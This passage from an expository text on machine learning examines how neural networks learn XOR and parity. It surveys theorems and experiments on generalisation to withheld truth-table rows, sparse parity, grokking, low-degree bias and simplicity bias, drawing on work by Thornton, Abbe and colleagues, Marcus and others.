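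Because it has no biases, this network could not have learned the strip from any training data. Multiplying both inputs by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so the network must put (0.1, 0.1) in the same class as (1, 1), but the strip puts them in different classes. In the 0-and-1 coding, (0.1, 0.1) is (0.55, 0.55), where the strip gives 1 and the quadrant rule gives 0.

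### Do large networks find XOR hard?

*Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (Bennett and Gobet, 2025) presents CogAct, a psychological model of concept learning. Bennett and Gobet motivate it partly by saying that a network of 10 neurons can handle AND, OR and XOR but not real images, whereas one of 1,000 neurons can classify images but "loses the ability to learn simple binary logic". They use this to illustrate the bias-variance dilemma, in which a model that is too simple can't fit a complex pattern and one that is too flexible fits accidents of its training data.

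Brutzkus and Globerson's theorem contradicts the claim in the case of XOR. Their network with 1,000 hidden units has k = 500, and the proof guarantees that it succeeds within 17 steps with a probability of more than 99.7%. The network with four hidden units usually fails. However, the proof requires the starting weights and the step size to shrink as the network grows, so a large network might well fail with a small network's settings. The remedy would be to reduce the step size rather than the number of units.

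The dilemma doesn't fit XOR either. Variance appears as errors on new cases, and if training includes all four rows of the truth table, there are no new Boolean cases. If a row is missing, the other three don't determine its output, whatever the size of the network.

Brutzkus and Globerson extended the problem to study how networks handle new inputs. Each input is a list of d pairs, and the answer is positive if at least one pair is (1, 1) or (−1, −1). The network applies each hidden unit to every pair and keeps that unit's largest response. If every positive training example contains all four kinds of pair and every negative one contains both (1, −1) and (−1, 1), a network can fit the examples perfectly by detecting only (1, 1) and (1, −1). Such a network misclassifies an input in which (−1, −1) is the only positive pair and (1, −1) also appears.

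With k = 2, gradient descent reaches an incomplete solution of this kind with probability at least 68%, even though training error is zero. With k of 120 or more, it learns the intended rule with probability above 99%. This guarantee covers every possible binary input, including kinds absent from training, so it holds regardless of how often each input appears in testing.

The result also bounds how much data each network needs. If 98% of the inputs in each class contain the full set of pairs, the large network needs at most two examples to get its error below 0.5% with 95% confidence, while the small one needs at least 129. If 70% or fewer contain the full set, the theorem doesn't guarantee any difference.

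This result supports a rule description more strongly than the others, though part of the rule is built into the network. Because the network applies the same units to every pair and keeps the largest response, it already tests whether some pair has a certain property. Training only has to find that property, and there are only four kinds of pair.

### Clusters with wrong labels

*Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version of XOR in which inputs vary around the corners of the square and some labels are wrong, as often happens with real measurements. The inputs are points in p dimensions, scattered around four centres, μ1, −μ1, μ2 and −μ2, where μ1 and μ2 are at right angles and equally long. Points around μ1 and −μ1 have the label +1, and points around μ2 and −μ2 have the label −1, so opposite clusters share a label,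 as opposite corners of the XOR square do. A small constant fraction of the n training labels are then flipped at random.

The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases. Half of the units, on average, add to the output and half subtract from it, and training again changes only the weights from the inputs. The theorem describes three facts about training, which hold with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of examples and the number of hidden units grow:

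- From step 1 to step √n, the network classifies every training point according to its given label, including the flipped ones.
- At step 1, its error on new points is close to 50%, which is no better than guessing.
- From about step n^0.01 (times a constant) to step √n, its error on new points is close to zero.

Researchers call the late improvement grokking, meaning that a network generalises well only some time after fitting its training data. They call the final state benign overfitting, because the network has memorised wrong labels without making its answers on other inputs worse.

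The proof shows why the first step is bad. Starting from tiny weights, one large step pushes the adding units roughly towards S, the sum of all training points, each multiplied by its label, and the subtracting units towards −S. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, the bends in the ReLUs cancel and the network behaves like a single linear unit that computes S·x.

This linear unit fits the training data because the points have so many dimensions that any two of them are almost at right angles. When x is a training point, its own term in S·x is much larger than all the others combined, so the unit returns that point's label, in effect looking it up in a table. It fails on new points for the same reason that a single unit fails on XOR. If S·x is positive near μ1, it is negative near −μ1, but both clusters have the same label, so the unit gets one cluster in each opposite pair right and the other wrong.

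Over the next steps, the units specialise. An adding unit that happens to respond to more points around μ1 than around −μ1 keeps moving towards μ1, because most of those points have the label +1. Its alignment with μ1 grows in proportion to the number of steps. Subtracting units respond to the same points, but their pulls towards μ1 and −μ1 nearly cancel, so their alignment with μ1 grows far more slowly. After enough steps, the adding units mostly detect μ1 and −μ1, and the subtracting units mostly detect μ2 and −μ2.

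If each group is evenly balanced between its two directions, the output for a new point x is roughly proportional to |μ1·x| − |μ2·x|. This is the quadrant rule rotated to fit the clusters, and it gives each point the label of the nearest centre. The network still returns the wrong labels for the mislabelled training points, so it has learned XOR of the clusters along with exceptions that almost never affect a new point.

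Training accuracy is 100% from step 1 onward, so it can't distinguish the table-like network from the later one, but accuracy on new points can. The new points have correct labels and come from the same four clusters as the training data. The theorem doesn't cover points far from all four centres, or a test in which one cluster was missing from training.

The assumptions are also extreme. The number of dimensions, p, must be at least n² times the squared length of μ1, and that squared length must be at least n^0.51·√p (both up to a constant). Together, these conditions require p to be at least about n^5. For 100 training points, that is more than 10 billion dimensions, before counting the constants. Xu and colleagues also trained real networks, and the results follow the same pattern. They leave open what happens with fewer dimensions or after step √n.

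The strength of the signal also affects whether a network memorises mislabelled points before it learns the clusters. In an earlier theorem by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett, the cluster centres lie further apart relative to the scatter, and the network learns the clusters without first memorising the flipped labels. If training is stopped early, the network classifies clean test points perfectly but still disagrees with roughly the fraction of training labels that were flipped.

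### Finding two relevant bits among many

Sparse parity also makes XOR harder, by hiding it among irrelevant bits. In the smallest case, the input has d bits, each −1 or 1, and the label is x1·x2, which is 1 when the first two bits agree.

Methods with fixed features do badly here. A kernel method uses a predetermined measure of similarity between inputs, and its output is a weighted sum of a new input's similarities to the training examples. Only the weights depend on the labels. Very wide networks can behave nearly like kernel methods if their hidden weights barely change during training. Researchers call the corresponding kernel the neural tangent kernel.

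With d input bits, any of d(d − 1)/2 pairs could be the relevant one, and the labels for different pairs are uncorrelated over random inputs. Given n training examples, the kernel method can only produce combinations of the same n functions, whichever pair is relevant. Those functions can fully account for at most n uncorrelated targets, or partly account for more. Averaged over all pairs, the method therefore captures at most a fraction n / (d(d − 1)/2) of the target. For 100 bits there are 4,950 pairs, so 1,000 examples capture at most about a fifth of the target on average, and capturing half takes at least 2,475 examples.

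A network whose hidden weights move during training can build a feature for the right pair. This can start from a hidden unit that has small random weights and adds to the output. Early in training, the average update to each of its weights w_i is proportional to the average of label × x_i over the inputs that switch the unit on. For the first bit, label × x1 equals x1·x2·x1, which is x2. If w2 is positive, x2 is more often 1 when the unit is on, so the average update to w1 is also positive. Likewise, the average update to w2 has the same sign as w1. Two weights with the same sign therefore reinforce each other and grow exponentially. For an irrelevant bit, the average involves a product of three different bits and is smaller by a factor of about d, so that weight hardly changes.

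This also suggests that training needs more than roughly d examples, because the push on a relevant weight starts at roughly 1/√d, while the random error in an average over n examples is roughly 1/√n.

In 2023, Margalit Glasgow proved a theorem about learning XOR with a ReLU network that has one hidden layer, using ordinary training of both layers on small batches of examples. When the inputs are random strings of d bits, about d examples, multiplied by some power of log d, are enough for the error on new random strings to approach zero as d grows. Multiplying the number of bits by ten multiplies this count by only a little more than ten, but it multiplies the minimum number of examples for the neural tangent kernel by about a hundred. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result by Wei and colleagues, which also showed that networks that learn features have better guarantees than the neural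 tangent kernel on this kind of problem.

In one sense, finding the two relevant bits is learning the rule. There are about 10^30 possible strings of 100 bits, so a few thousand examples are far too few to give a table of every case. A network that answers nearly all new strings correctly must have learned that the other 98 bits don't matter, which no single example shows.

The ordinary four-row truth table remains after that, and each row appears in about a quarter of random training strings, so the network doesn't have to work out a row it has never seen. If every training string had at most one of the two relevant bits on, the theorem would no longer apply, and the examples would fit both OR and XOR.

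The guarantee is also an average over random strings. For 50-bit strings, an error rate of 0.1% allows about a trillion wrong answers, which need not be scattered evenly. Suppose a hidden unit has a weight of 1 on each relevant bit and 0.05 on each of the other 98. On a typical random string, the irrelevant bits mostly cancel and contribute about 0.5 in total. On a string chosen so that their contributions all have the same sign, they add up to 4.9, more than the two relevant bits combined. A designer who wants the network to check whether the first two bits agree wants a correct answer for that string too, but the theorem doesn't guarantee one.

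### Far from the training data

These guarantees all concern binary strings or points near fixed clusters. Much farther from these inputs, the structure of a ReLU network constrains its outputs regardless of the training data.

Along any straight line away from the origin, the total input to each unit of a single hidden layer changes at a constant rate, so it passes through zero at most once. After the last unit has switched on or off, the output follows a straight line with no more bends, so it can cross the threshold of 0.5 at most once from there. A network with more layers has more bends, but still a finite number, so the same conclusion holds.

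The size of such a network limits how far it can follow the odd-sum rule. Along x2 = 0, the output must cross the threshold 1,024 times to follow the rule up to a sum of 1,024, once between each whole number and the next. With m units in one hidden layer, the output has at most m + 1 straight pieces along that line, and each piece crosses the threshold at most once, so the network needs at least 1,023 hidden units.

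A deeper network needs far fewer units. The hand-built network from earlier, h1 − 2·h2, turns a sum between 0 and 2 into a single tooth that rises to 1 and falls back to 0. Doubling that output and feeding it into another copy of the same two units gives two teeth, a third copy gives four, and ten copies give 512. If the sum is first divided by 512, the peaks fall exactly on the odd numbers from 1 to 1,023. Twenty hidden units therefore apply the odd-sum rule correctly up to 1,024. For any larger sum, the first copy's output is negative and the next copy turns it into 0, so the network always outputs "even".

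That is quarity in numerical form, with the cutoff at 1,024.

This argument assumes that the network has a last bend, which an infinitely wide network need not have. For that case, Keyulu Xu and colleagues proved in their 2020 paper *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained in the neural tangent kernel regime, also approaches a straight line in every direction from the origin. The remaining deviation in slope shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the distance. In their experiments, trained networks often became nearly linear just outside the range of the training data.

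The networks without biases in the theorems above are even more limited. The class they assign never changes along a ray from the origin, so they must give (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0) the same answer. They can compute XOR on the corners of the square, but under the odd-sum rule, a network that classifies (1, 0) correctly must get (2, 0) wrong because its sum is even.

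## Experiments that withhold part of the truth table

The smallest experiment of this kind withholds one row of XOR. Suppose a learner trains on (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), with targets 0, 1 and 1. A single linear unit can fit these three rows exactly by computing x1 + x2. On the withheld row, (1, 1), it outputs 2. With a cutoff of 0.5, that counts as 1, whereas XOR gives 0, so the unit has learned OR.

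Withholding a different row changes the linear fit, but the fit still gets the withheld row wrong. Without (0, 0), the exact linear fit is 2 − x1 − x2, which gives 2 at (0, 0), where XOR is 0. Without (0, 1), it is x1 − x2, which gives −1 at (0, 1), where XOR is 1. Withholding (1, 0) gives the same result with x1 and x2 swapped.

All of these answers are consistent with the data, because the first three rows fit OR as well as they fit XOR. A network with hidden units can compute either function, so its answer at (1, 1) shows which one its training favours. One row is very little evidence, but parity on more bits allows the same test with many more withheld rows.

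### Thornton's four-bit test

Chris Thornton, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, noticed that researchers usually trained networks on the whole parity truth table, which left no rows for testing generalisation. In *Parity*, Thornton (1995) withheld one randomly chosen row of the 16 in four-bit parity and trained networks on the other 15 with backpropagation. The networks had one hidden layer of 3 to 80 units. For each size, he collected 20 runs that ended with negligible error on the training rows and measured the average gap between the target and the output on the withheld row.

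Guessing would give an average gap of 0.5. The networks tended to do much worse, and they didn't generalise with any size of hidden layer. Thornton kept only the runs that had fitted the other 15 rows, so the failures can't be due to training that got stuck.

Other learning methods fail in the same way. Thornton (1996), in *Backpropagation Can't Do Parity Generalisation*, also tested C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, which classify a case by checking one input at a time. He withheld each of the 16 rows in turn, and C4.5 got the withheld row wrong every time. Random guessing would do this about once in 65,000 attempts.

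### Why the answer is worse than a guess

Thornton traced the failure to a property he called statistical neutrality. In the full parity table, knowing any single bit does not help predict the output, so a learner that looks for associations between single inputs and the output will find none. Of the eight rows where the first bit is 1, for example, four have the output 1 and four have the output 0, and the same is true of every other bit.

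Removing a row from the parity table creates correlations between the input bits and the output, all of which favor the wrong output for that row. Suppose the withheld row is (1, 1, 1, 1), whose parity is 0. Of the seven training rows that still have a first bit of 1, three have the output 0 and four have the output 1, so the wrong answer has a frequency of 4/7. Each of the other bits is equally misleading, and combinations of bits are more so.

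| Bit values fixed to match the withheld row | Training rows that match | Rows with the wrong answer | Frequency of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Two | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 100% |

The last line describes the withheld row's nearest neighbours, the four rows that differ from it in one bit. Changing one bit always reverses parity, so all four have the opposite output. According to Thornton, backpropagation picks up this "phoney association", which leads it to the wrong answer.

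With more bits, single inputs give weaker evidence for the wrong answer. In ten-bit parity with one row missing, 511 of the remaining rows share a given bit with the missing row, and 256 of them, barely more than half, have the opposite output. But the missing row's ten nearest neighbours all have the opposite output, so a learner that relies on close resemblance would still get it wrong.

Thornton distinguished these associations from others that do help a learner. An association created by how a problem is encoded usually holds across the whole table, including the withheld rows, while one created by deleting rows exists only in the remaining rows.

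### The objection that no learner could do better

One response to Thornton's result is that it is not evidence about networks. Fifteen rows of four-bit parity fit exactly two Boolean functions, parity itself and parity with the output reversed on the missing row, and the data don't favor either. A learner that always chose parity would be wrong whenever the designer intended the other function.

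Thornton replied that the claim of impossibility looks suspicious when only one row in 16 is missing. This is the weaker of his two replies, because 15 examples leave the sixteenth output as undetermined as three examples leave the fourth. His other reply was that neutrality is common outside mathematics. A rule about a relation among the inputs often leaves each input uninformative by itself, and most interesting rules are about such relations.

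Thornton illustrated this with a table of 16 statements such as "person consumes heat" and "computer dislikes silicon", each labelled yes or no. People consume heat and moisture but not electricity or silicon, computers do the opposite, and changing "consumes" to "dislikes" flips every answer. This table is as neutral as parity, and when one statement was withheld from training, backpropagation did about as well on it as guessing. But when he gave each word its own input, a network with only two hidden units reliably got the withheld statement right. The same recoding didn't help with four-bit parity.

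The difference probably comes from the truth tables. Heat and moisture always get the same label, so when "person consumes heat" is missing, "person consumes moisture" can take its place. Because each word has its own input, training can give the two words the same role. In four-bit parity, no other row can replace a missing one in this way.

In *Trading spaces*, Clark and Thornton (1997) used the parity result to argue more broadly that some regularities appear in the statistics of the data only after a systematic recoding. Robert Damper objected that parity is not a generalisation problem, so an algorithm's failure to learn it shows nothing. He repeated this in *Parity still isn't a generalisation problem* (1998), adding that different algorithms fail in different patterns and that one of them might produce the "intended" function by luck. In *Reading the generalizer's mind*, Thornton and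 Clark (1998) replied that his arguments allow other conclusions.

Damper is right that a wrong answer on the sixteenth row isn't an error of reasoning from the data, but the answer is still informative. If the networks were equally likely to learn either function, they would have been right about half the time, and they were right much less often. Thornton's runs are therefore evidence that backpropagation tends to learn the exception rather than the rule.

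### Random weights and symmetric weights

The preference might come from backpropagation or from the networks themselves. In *Constraining Solution Space to Improve Generalization*, a commentary on Clark and Thornton's paper, Bullinaria separated the two by choosing weights at random instead of training. He drew all 25 weights and biases of a network with four hidden units from between −16 and 16, then checked whether the network was right on 15 rows of four-bit parity. It took 11.8 billion draws to find 20 networks that were, and all 20 were wrong on the remaining row.

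Nearly all the weight settings that fit 15 rows appear to give the wrong answer on the sixteenth, and a learning method would reach one of the others only if something favoured them. Bullinaria's explanation is that each hidden unit cuts the input space with a flat surface, and a surface placed at random is likely to leave the missing row on the same side as its nearest neighbours.

He then repeated the search but required each hidden unit to have the same weight on all four inputs, which left 13 numbers to choose. Finding 20 solutions took 16.3 million draws, about 700 times fewer than before, and all 20 were right on the missing row.

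Whether symmetry guarantees this, as Bullinaria says it does, depends on which row is missing. A network with equal input weights responds only to the number of 1s. If the missing row is (1, 1, 0, 0), the five other rows with two 1s determine the output. If it is (1, 1, 1, 1) or (0, 0, 0, 0), no other row has the same number of 1s, so the network could give either output. In two-bit XOR, symmetry determines the output for (0, 1) from (1, 0), but it doesn't determine the output for (1, 1), because OR is also symmetric and differs from XOR only on that row.

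Equal weights also give the network part of the rule, namely that the order of the bits doesn't matter. A designer who knows this can reasonably build it in, but the network should then be credited only with learning how the answer depends on the number of 1s.

Bullinaria also criticized the four-bit test because its networks have more weights and biases than training rows, so there is little pressure to find a compact solution. A six-bit parity network with six hidden units would have 49 weights and biases for 64 rows. Weijters, van den Bosch and Postma likewise blamed a lack of constraints. They reported that a suitably constrained network with one hidden layer can learn a different neutral task, calculations with calendar dates, without anyone first breaking it into easier parts.

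### Freezing one input

Withholding a single row of the truth table tests a network on only one combination of inputs. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues withheld half of the rows. They kept one input constant during training, then let it vary in the test.

XOR becomes multiplication if the bit 0 is written as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. The product x1·x2 is −1, meaning true, only when exactly one input is −1. Any Boolean function can be written as a weighted sum of products of its inputs, and the degree of a product is the number of inputs in it. XOR is a single product of degree two, and four-bit parity is a single product of degree four.

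If x2 is +1 throughout training, then x1·x2 and x1 are equal on every example. The network could use either one, or any mixture whose coefficients add up to 1.

| x1 | x2 | In training | XOR, x1·x2 | x1 alone | Even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 | −1 | 0 |

The function x1 is wrong on the whole unseen half. The even mixture, which has the smallest coefficients overall, outputs 0 on that half, so it predicts neither answer.

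Abbe and colleagues proposed that gradient descent on common kinds of network tends to find the lowest-degree function that fits the training data, which here is x1 alone. If so, the error should equal the influence of the frozen input, which one can calculate before training. For a function with outputs of +1 and −1, an input's influence is the probability that flipping it changes the correct answer. In XOR, flipping either input always changes the answer, so each has an influence of 1, the largest possible value. An input that the function doesn't depend on has an influence of 0, and freezing it adds no error.

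Their main experiment used a harder function of 11 bits. The first three bits act as a pointer to a position among the other eight, and the label is the majority vote of the window of up to three bits that starts there. They froze each of those eight bits in turn, trained the network 40 times for each one, and compared its average error with the influence of the frozen bit. They tested three kinds of network:

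- A plain layered network with four hidden layers had errors close to the predicted values.
- So did a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, which weighs the parts of its input against each other.
- An MLP-Mixer, which alternates between combining information within positions and across them, followed the same trend but with a consistent offset from the prediction.

They also tracked which products the networks learned. In the first two kinds of network, a product without the frozen bit grew faster during training than the same product multiplied by that bit. The difference was smaller in the MLP-Mixer, which sometimes learned both equally.

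They proved part of this for linear models. When an input is always +1, its weight and the bias receive identical updates at every step. A linear model that starts near zero therefore splits any constant part of the target evenly between the two, unlike the low-degree solution. In their experiments, adding linear layers or using smaller starting weights moved the result towards the low-degree solution. The preference for that solution therefore depends partly on how a network represents its function and where its training starts.

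*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), a sequel by Abbe, Bengio and two colleagues, extended the question to any region that training leaves out. It starts from the premise that generalization there is not guaranteed, but that each algorithm still favours some solutions. For functions of a few relevant bits, it gives proofs or experiments in which several models learn the function that fits the training data with the least weight on high-degree products of bits. These models include some Transformers, some linear networks, and models that train only the output weights on top of a fixed random layer. The preference can fade in other settings.

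### What low degree means for a missing row

The same idea accounts exactly for Thornton's task, if we assume a learner that fits the 15 training rows perfectly without using the product of all four bits. For any sum of lower-degree products, multiplying its value on each of the 16 rows by that row's parity and adding up the results gives 0. On each training row, the fitted value equals the parity, so the product is 1 and the 15 rows contribute 15. The missing row must therefore contribute −15, which means the learner's output there is −15 times the correct value.

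For XOR with three training rows, the factor is −3. In this coding, the fit is x1 + x2 − 1, which gives −3 at (−1, −1), where the correct value is +1. This fit is the OR answer from the beginning of the section in a different coding.

The lower-degree solution is simpler only in its degree. Four-bit parity is one product with a coefficient of 1, while the lower-degree solution needs 15 terms, each with a coefficient of 1 or −1. A learner that preferred the shortest formula would choose parity. Abbe and colleagues make a similar point about their pointer function, where a preference for short descriptions could recover symmetries that a preference for low degree misses. Claims that networks favour simple functions therefore don't predict much about XOR without a specific measure of simplicity.

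The curriculum in the 2023 sequel uses the bias toward low-degree functions to speed up training. It starts with strings that contain few 1s and gradually adds strings with more. With two bits and a limit of one 1, the first stage is exactly the three-row problem, and the network learns something like the sum. The second stage adds (1, 1), and the network has to correct its output for that row.

The curriculum helps when most bits are irrelevant. In random strings, no single bit is associated with the parity of the relevant ones. But in a string with only one 1, the output is 1 if that bit is relevant and 0 if it isn't, so the network can learn in the first stage which bits matter. In later stages, it only has to learn how those bits combine. This makes learning faster, but it doesn't help a network generalize to kinds of string it has never seen, because the curriculum eventually includes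 the kinds that were missing at first.

### Marcus's argument about the training space

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already argued in a 1998 paper and his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that networks trained by backpropagation fail in this way for a structural reason. His best-known example uses the simple rule of copying the input. A network has to reproduce four-bit numbers, but every training example is even, so the last bit is always 0. When given 1111 after seeing such examples, people usually answer 1111, but Marcus's networks tended to answer 1110.

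The learning rule causes this. Each weight change is proportional to the sending unit's output, so the weights from an input that is always 0 stay at their random starting values. The output unit for the last bit has only had 0 as its target, and what the other output units have learned about copying is stored in their own weights and doesn't carry over to it. Marcus concluded that such a network can generalise within its training space, the region covered by the feature values in its training data, but can't extend a relation beyond it.

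XOR with one input held constant is an example of this. If x2 is always 0 in training, the target is simply x1, and the weights from x2 keep their small starting values. When x2 is 1 in the test, the output hardly changes, although it should reverse.

One reply is to recode the inputs so that a new item shares features with familiar ones and the network can treat it like them. Marcus accepts that this works, but says it does so by moving the item inside the training space. In Thornton's example of statements about people and computers, recoding turned a guess into a reliable answer without any change to the learning method.

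Another reply is to share weights. A network that applies the same small set of weights to every bit will copy the last bit correctly, because it learned to copy from the other three. This shows that a network can do the task, but it doesn't really rebut Marcus. He objected only to networks that have no built-in way of applying one operation to many different inputs, and sharing weights across positions is one way to build that in.

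Damper's objection applies here too. The even numbers also fit the rule "copy the first three bits and write 0", and nothing in the data excludes it. Marcus's evidence that people choose the other rule shows that people and these networks have different preferences, not that the networks have misread the examples. (Experiments that give people three quadrants of an XOR pattern test this directly and belong with the other comparisons.)

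### When new combinations come out right

Thornton's and Marcus's networks failed, but networks often handle new combinations of familiar parts. In *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (2025), Samuel Lippl and Kim Stachenfeld offer a theory of when to expect each outcome. They analyse kernel methods in which the similarity of two inputs depends only on which components the two inputs share.

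They prove that such a model assigns a value to each component and to each combination of components that occurred in training, and that its output for a new input can only be the sum of the values that apply. They call this conjunction-wise additivity.

When (1, 1) is withheld from XOR, the model can classify it using only its values for "x1 is 1" and "x2 is 1" and a constant. It has no value for the combination because no training example contained both 1s, so it cannot represent that the two inputs cancel. If the target had been OR, adding the two values would have given the right class. These models likewise cannot infer that A and C belong together after learning that A goes with B and B goes with C, because they have no value for the pair A and C.

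Another version of the experiment adds an irrelevant third bit and withholds only (1, 1, 1). The row (1, 1, 0) is still in training, so the model can learn a value for "x1 and x2 are both 1" and use it on the withheld row. It can therefore learn XOR of the first two bits.

A model that can represent the right answer may still fail to learn it, and Lippl and Stachenfeld identify two ways this can happen. The model may store part of each training answer under that example's full combination of components, which leaves too little in the values that carry over to new inputs. Or it may rely on a component that happened to go with the answer in training. They also trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision Transformers on tasks with this structure, and the theory captured how these networks behaved, even though they can change their features during training. The result therefore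 extends beyond kernels, although it doesn't prove that every trained network has the same limits.

### Sparse parity and delayed success

The strongest evidence against a general failure on parity comes from sparse parity, where only a few of the input bits are relevant. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues trained several kinds of network, including Transformers, on this task, using new random strings at each step. Accuracy stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. This delay grew roughly as the number of bits raised to a power that depends on how many are relevant. They showed that the weights on the relevant bits were already growing slowly while accuracy was flat, so the networks weren't searching at random.

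In *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023), William Merrill and colleagues instead used a fixed training set, which the network could memorise. It soon classified every training string correctly but did no better than guessing on new ones. Much later, its accuracy on new strings rose to nearly 100%. This is the delayed generalisation, or grokking, that Xu and colleagues proved can occur with XOR clusters. Merrill and colleagues attributed the late improvement to a small group of units that gradually took over from the larger group that had memorised the training set.

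More recent work has focused on how many examples training requires. In 2024, Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that a two-layer network can learn the parity of k bits among d from roughly d^(k−1) examples when trained with a version of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each update. For two relevant bits, this is about d examples, the same scaling as in Glasgow's theorem, but each further relevant bit multiplies that number by about d.

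These networks classify strings they have never seen. Why do they succeed when Thornton's networks, given 15 of the 16 possible rows, failed?

The main difference is whether the training set includes every combination of the relevant bits. Suppose three of 40 bits are relevant and the training set has 1,000 random strings. Each of the eight combinations of the relevant bits occurs in about 125 strings, so a new string is new only in its irrelevant bits. The same is true of the random strings in Glasgow's theorem. In Thornton's task, all four bits are relevant, so withholding a row removes the only example of its combination. Lippl and Stachenfeld's theory makes the same distinction between new inputs whose relevant combination occurred in training and those whose combination did not.

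The tasks also differ in whether similar inputs have the same output. All four neighbours of Thornton's withheld row have the opposite output. A 40-bit string with three relevant bits has 40 neighbours, and 37 of them have the same output as the string. Few of these neighbours will be in the training set, but the misleading association that Thornton found does not occur in this task.

Sparse parity experiments therefore show that a network can find the relevant bits and learn their complete truth table, but not that it can extend parity to a combination of those bits absent from its training data.

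Abbe and colleagues proved that gradient descent can't efficiently learn functions that are too sensitive to noise when the input also contains as many irrelevant bits as relevant ones. A function is more sensitive to noise if its output becomes less predictable when each bit has a small chance of flipping. With a 10% chance, the correlation between the parity before and after the flips is about 0.5 for three bits and about 0.00001 for 50 bits.

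The obstacle is the learning method, not the data. If a method considers only parities of subsets of the bits, each example becomes a linear equation modulo 2. Gaussian elimination can then find the correct subset from little more than 40 random examples of 40-bit strings, however many bits are relevant.

Supplying the intermediate steps during training can also get around the obstacle. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki split parity into a series of two-bit XORs and trained a simplified Transformer on the correct result of each. The model could then learn parity in a single update. This is close to the recoding that Clark and Thornton had in mind, since each intermediate target depends on only two earlier values. But training still covers all four rows of the XOR table for those two values.

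To match Thornton's experiment, one on sparse parity would have to remove every training string in which the relevant bits are all 1. With three relevant bits, that is an eighth of all strings. A fit that avoids the product of all three bits would then give −7 times the correct value on each removed string, by the same calculation that gave −15 for four bits. Adding more of the allowed strings wouldn't change this, because they would only repeat the seven combinations already in the training set.

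## Experiments in which a simpler rule also fits the data

Training data that include all four combinations of x1 and x2 still do not determine the intended rule if some other input predicts the label just as well.

Suppose a designer wants a network to report whether two sensors disagree. Their readings, x1 and x2, are each 0 or 1, so the intended rule is XOR. The machine that supplies the data also has an older device that turns on a warning light, x3, whenever the sensors disagree. x3 equals the label as long as the device works.

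| x1 | x2 | x3 | In training | XOR of x1 and x2 | Copy of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 |

XOR and copying x3 both get every training row right. On the other four rows, XOR is always right and copying x3 is always wrong. Because four of the eight possible rows are missing from the training data, 16 Boolean functions fit it, including these two and "x3 is on and so is at least one sensor".

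The usual check is to measure accuracy on data held out from training. Here, the held-out examples would come from the same machine with the device still working, so x3 would equal the label in every one. Both rules would score 100% however many of these examples were tested. Distinguishing the rules requires an example on which they disagree.

If x3 matched the label 95% of the time, ordinary test data would include some cases where they disagree, and copying x3 would score 95%, compared with 100% for XOR. But a designer who saw 95% could suspect a problem only if she knew that 100% was possible. With noisy sensors, she might well attribute the missing 5% to noise.

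### Why the easy input has a head start

With the bits written as +1 and −1 again, XOR is the product x1·x2. Over the four training rows, label × x3 is always 1, so gradient descent pushes the weight from x3 in the same direction on every example. Neither x1 nor x2 predicts the label by itself, so they don't help a linear unit. A hidden unit can still learn the product, but as with sparse parity, its weights start small and grow slowly at first. By the time they have grown, the weight from x3 has already removed most of the error, leaving little to drive further changes.

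Training tends to favour simpler functions among those that fit the data, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. Copying x3 is also the lowest-degree function that fits, so the preference Abbe and colleagues described would lead to the same choice.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how strong this preference is when the features don't always match the label. Each input had 32 bits. The first 16 carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer could extract, and the other 16 carried a difficult one that required XOR or parity. The difficult feature matched the label in 90% of examples, and the easy one in 50% to 100%, depending on the dataset. They trained a five-layer network on 256 examples, then measured its reliance on each feature using test data in which the other feature was unrelated to the label.

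When the easy feature was a poor guide, the network used the difficult one. As the easy feature became more accurate, the network switched to it too early, and already relied more on it when it was right only 80% of the time. At that accuracy, if the two features err independently, they disagree on 26% of examples, and the difficult one is right in about 69% of those. The best policy is therefore to ignore the easy feature.

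A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the switch. Suppose the difficult feature is the parity of some subset of its 16 bits. Of the 65,536 possible subsets, the best-matching wrong one would agree with the label on roughly 63% of 256 random examples, far below 90%. The examples therefore contain enough information for an exhaustive search to find the right subset.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that the easy feature, which the trained networks preferred, was already easier to recover from the last hidden layer of an untrained network. When they trained image networks on pictures where colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the networks mostly represented colour, which had also been easier to recover before training.

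### Complete reliance on the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, found a more extreme version. One of their features, a "slab", resembles XOR, which they did not use. The two classes alternate along a single coordinate in a slab feature, and along the sum of the inputs in XOR and parity, with three slabs for XOR and five for four-bit parity.

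They measured a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that classifies as well as possible using that feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece and a five-slab feature needs four. One dataset had 50 coordinates, one linear and 49 five-slab, and each alone was enough to predict the label perfectly.

Shah and colleagues tested which coordinates the trained networks used by shuffling the values of some coordinates across examples, which breaks their connection to the label. Shuffling the one linear coordinate lowered the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others made essentially no difference. Similarly, on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, the networks relied on the digit, not the vehicle.

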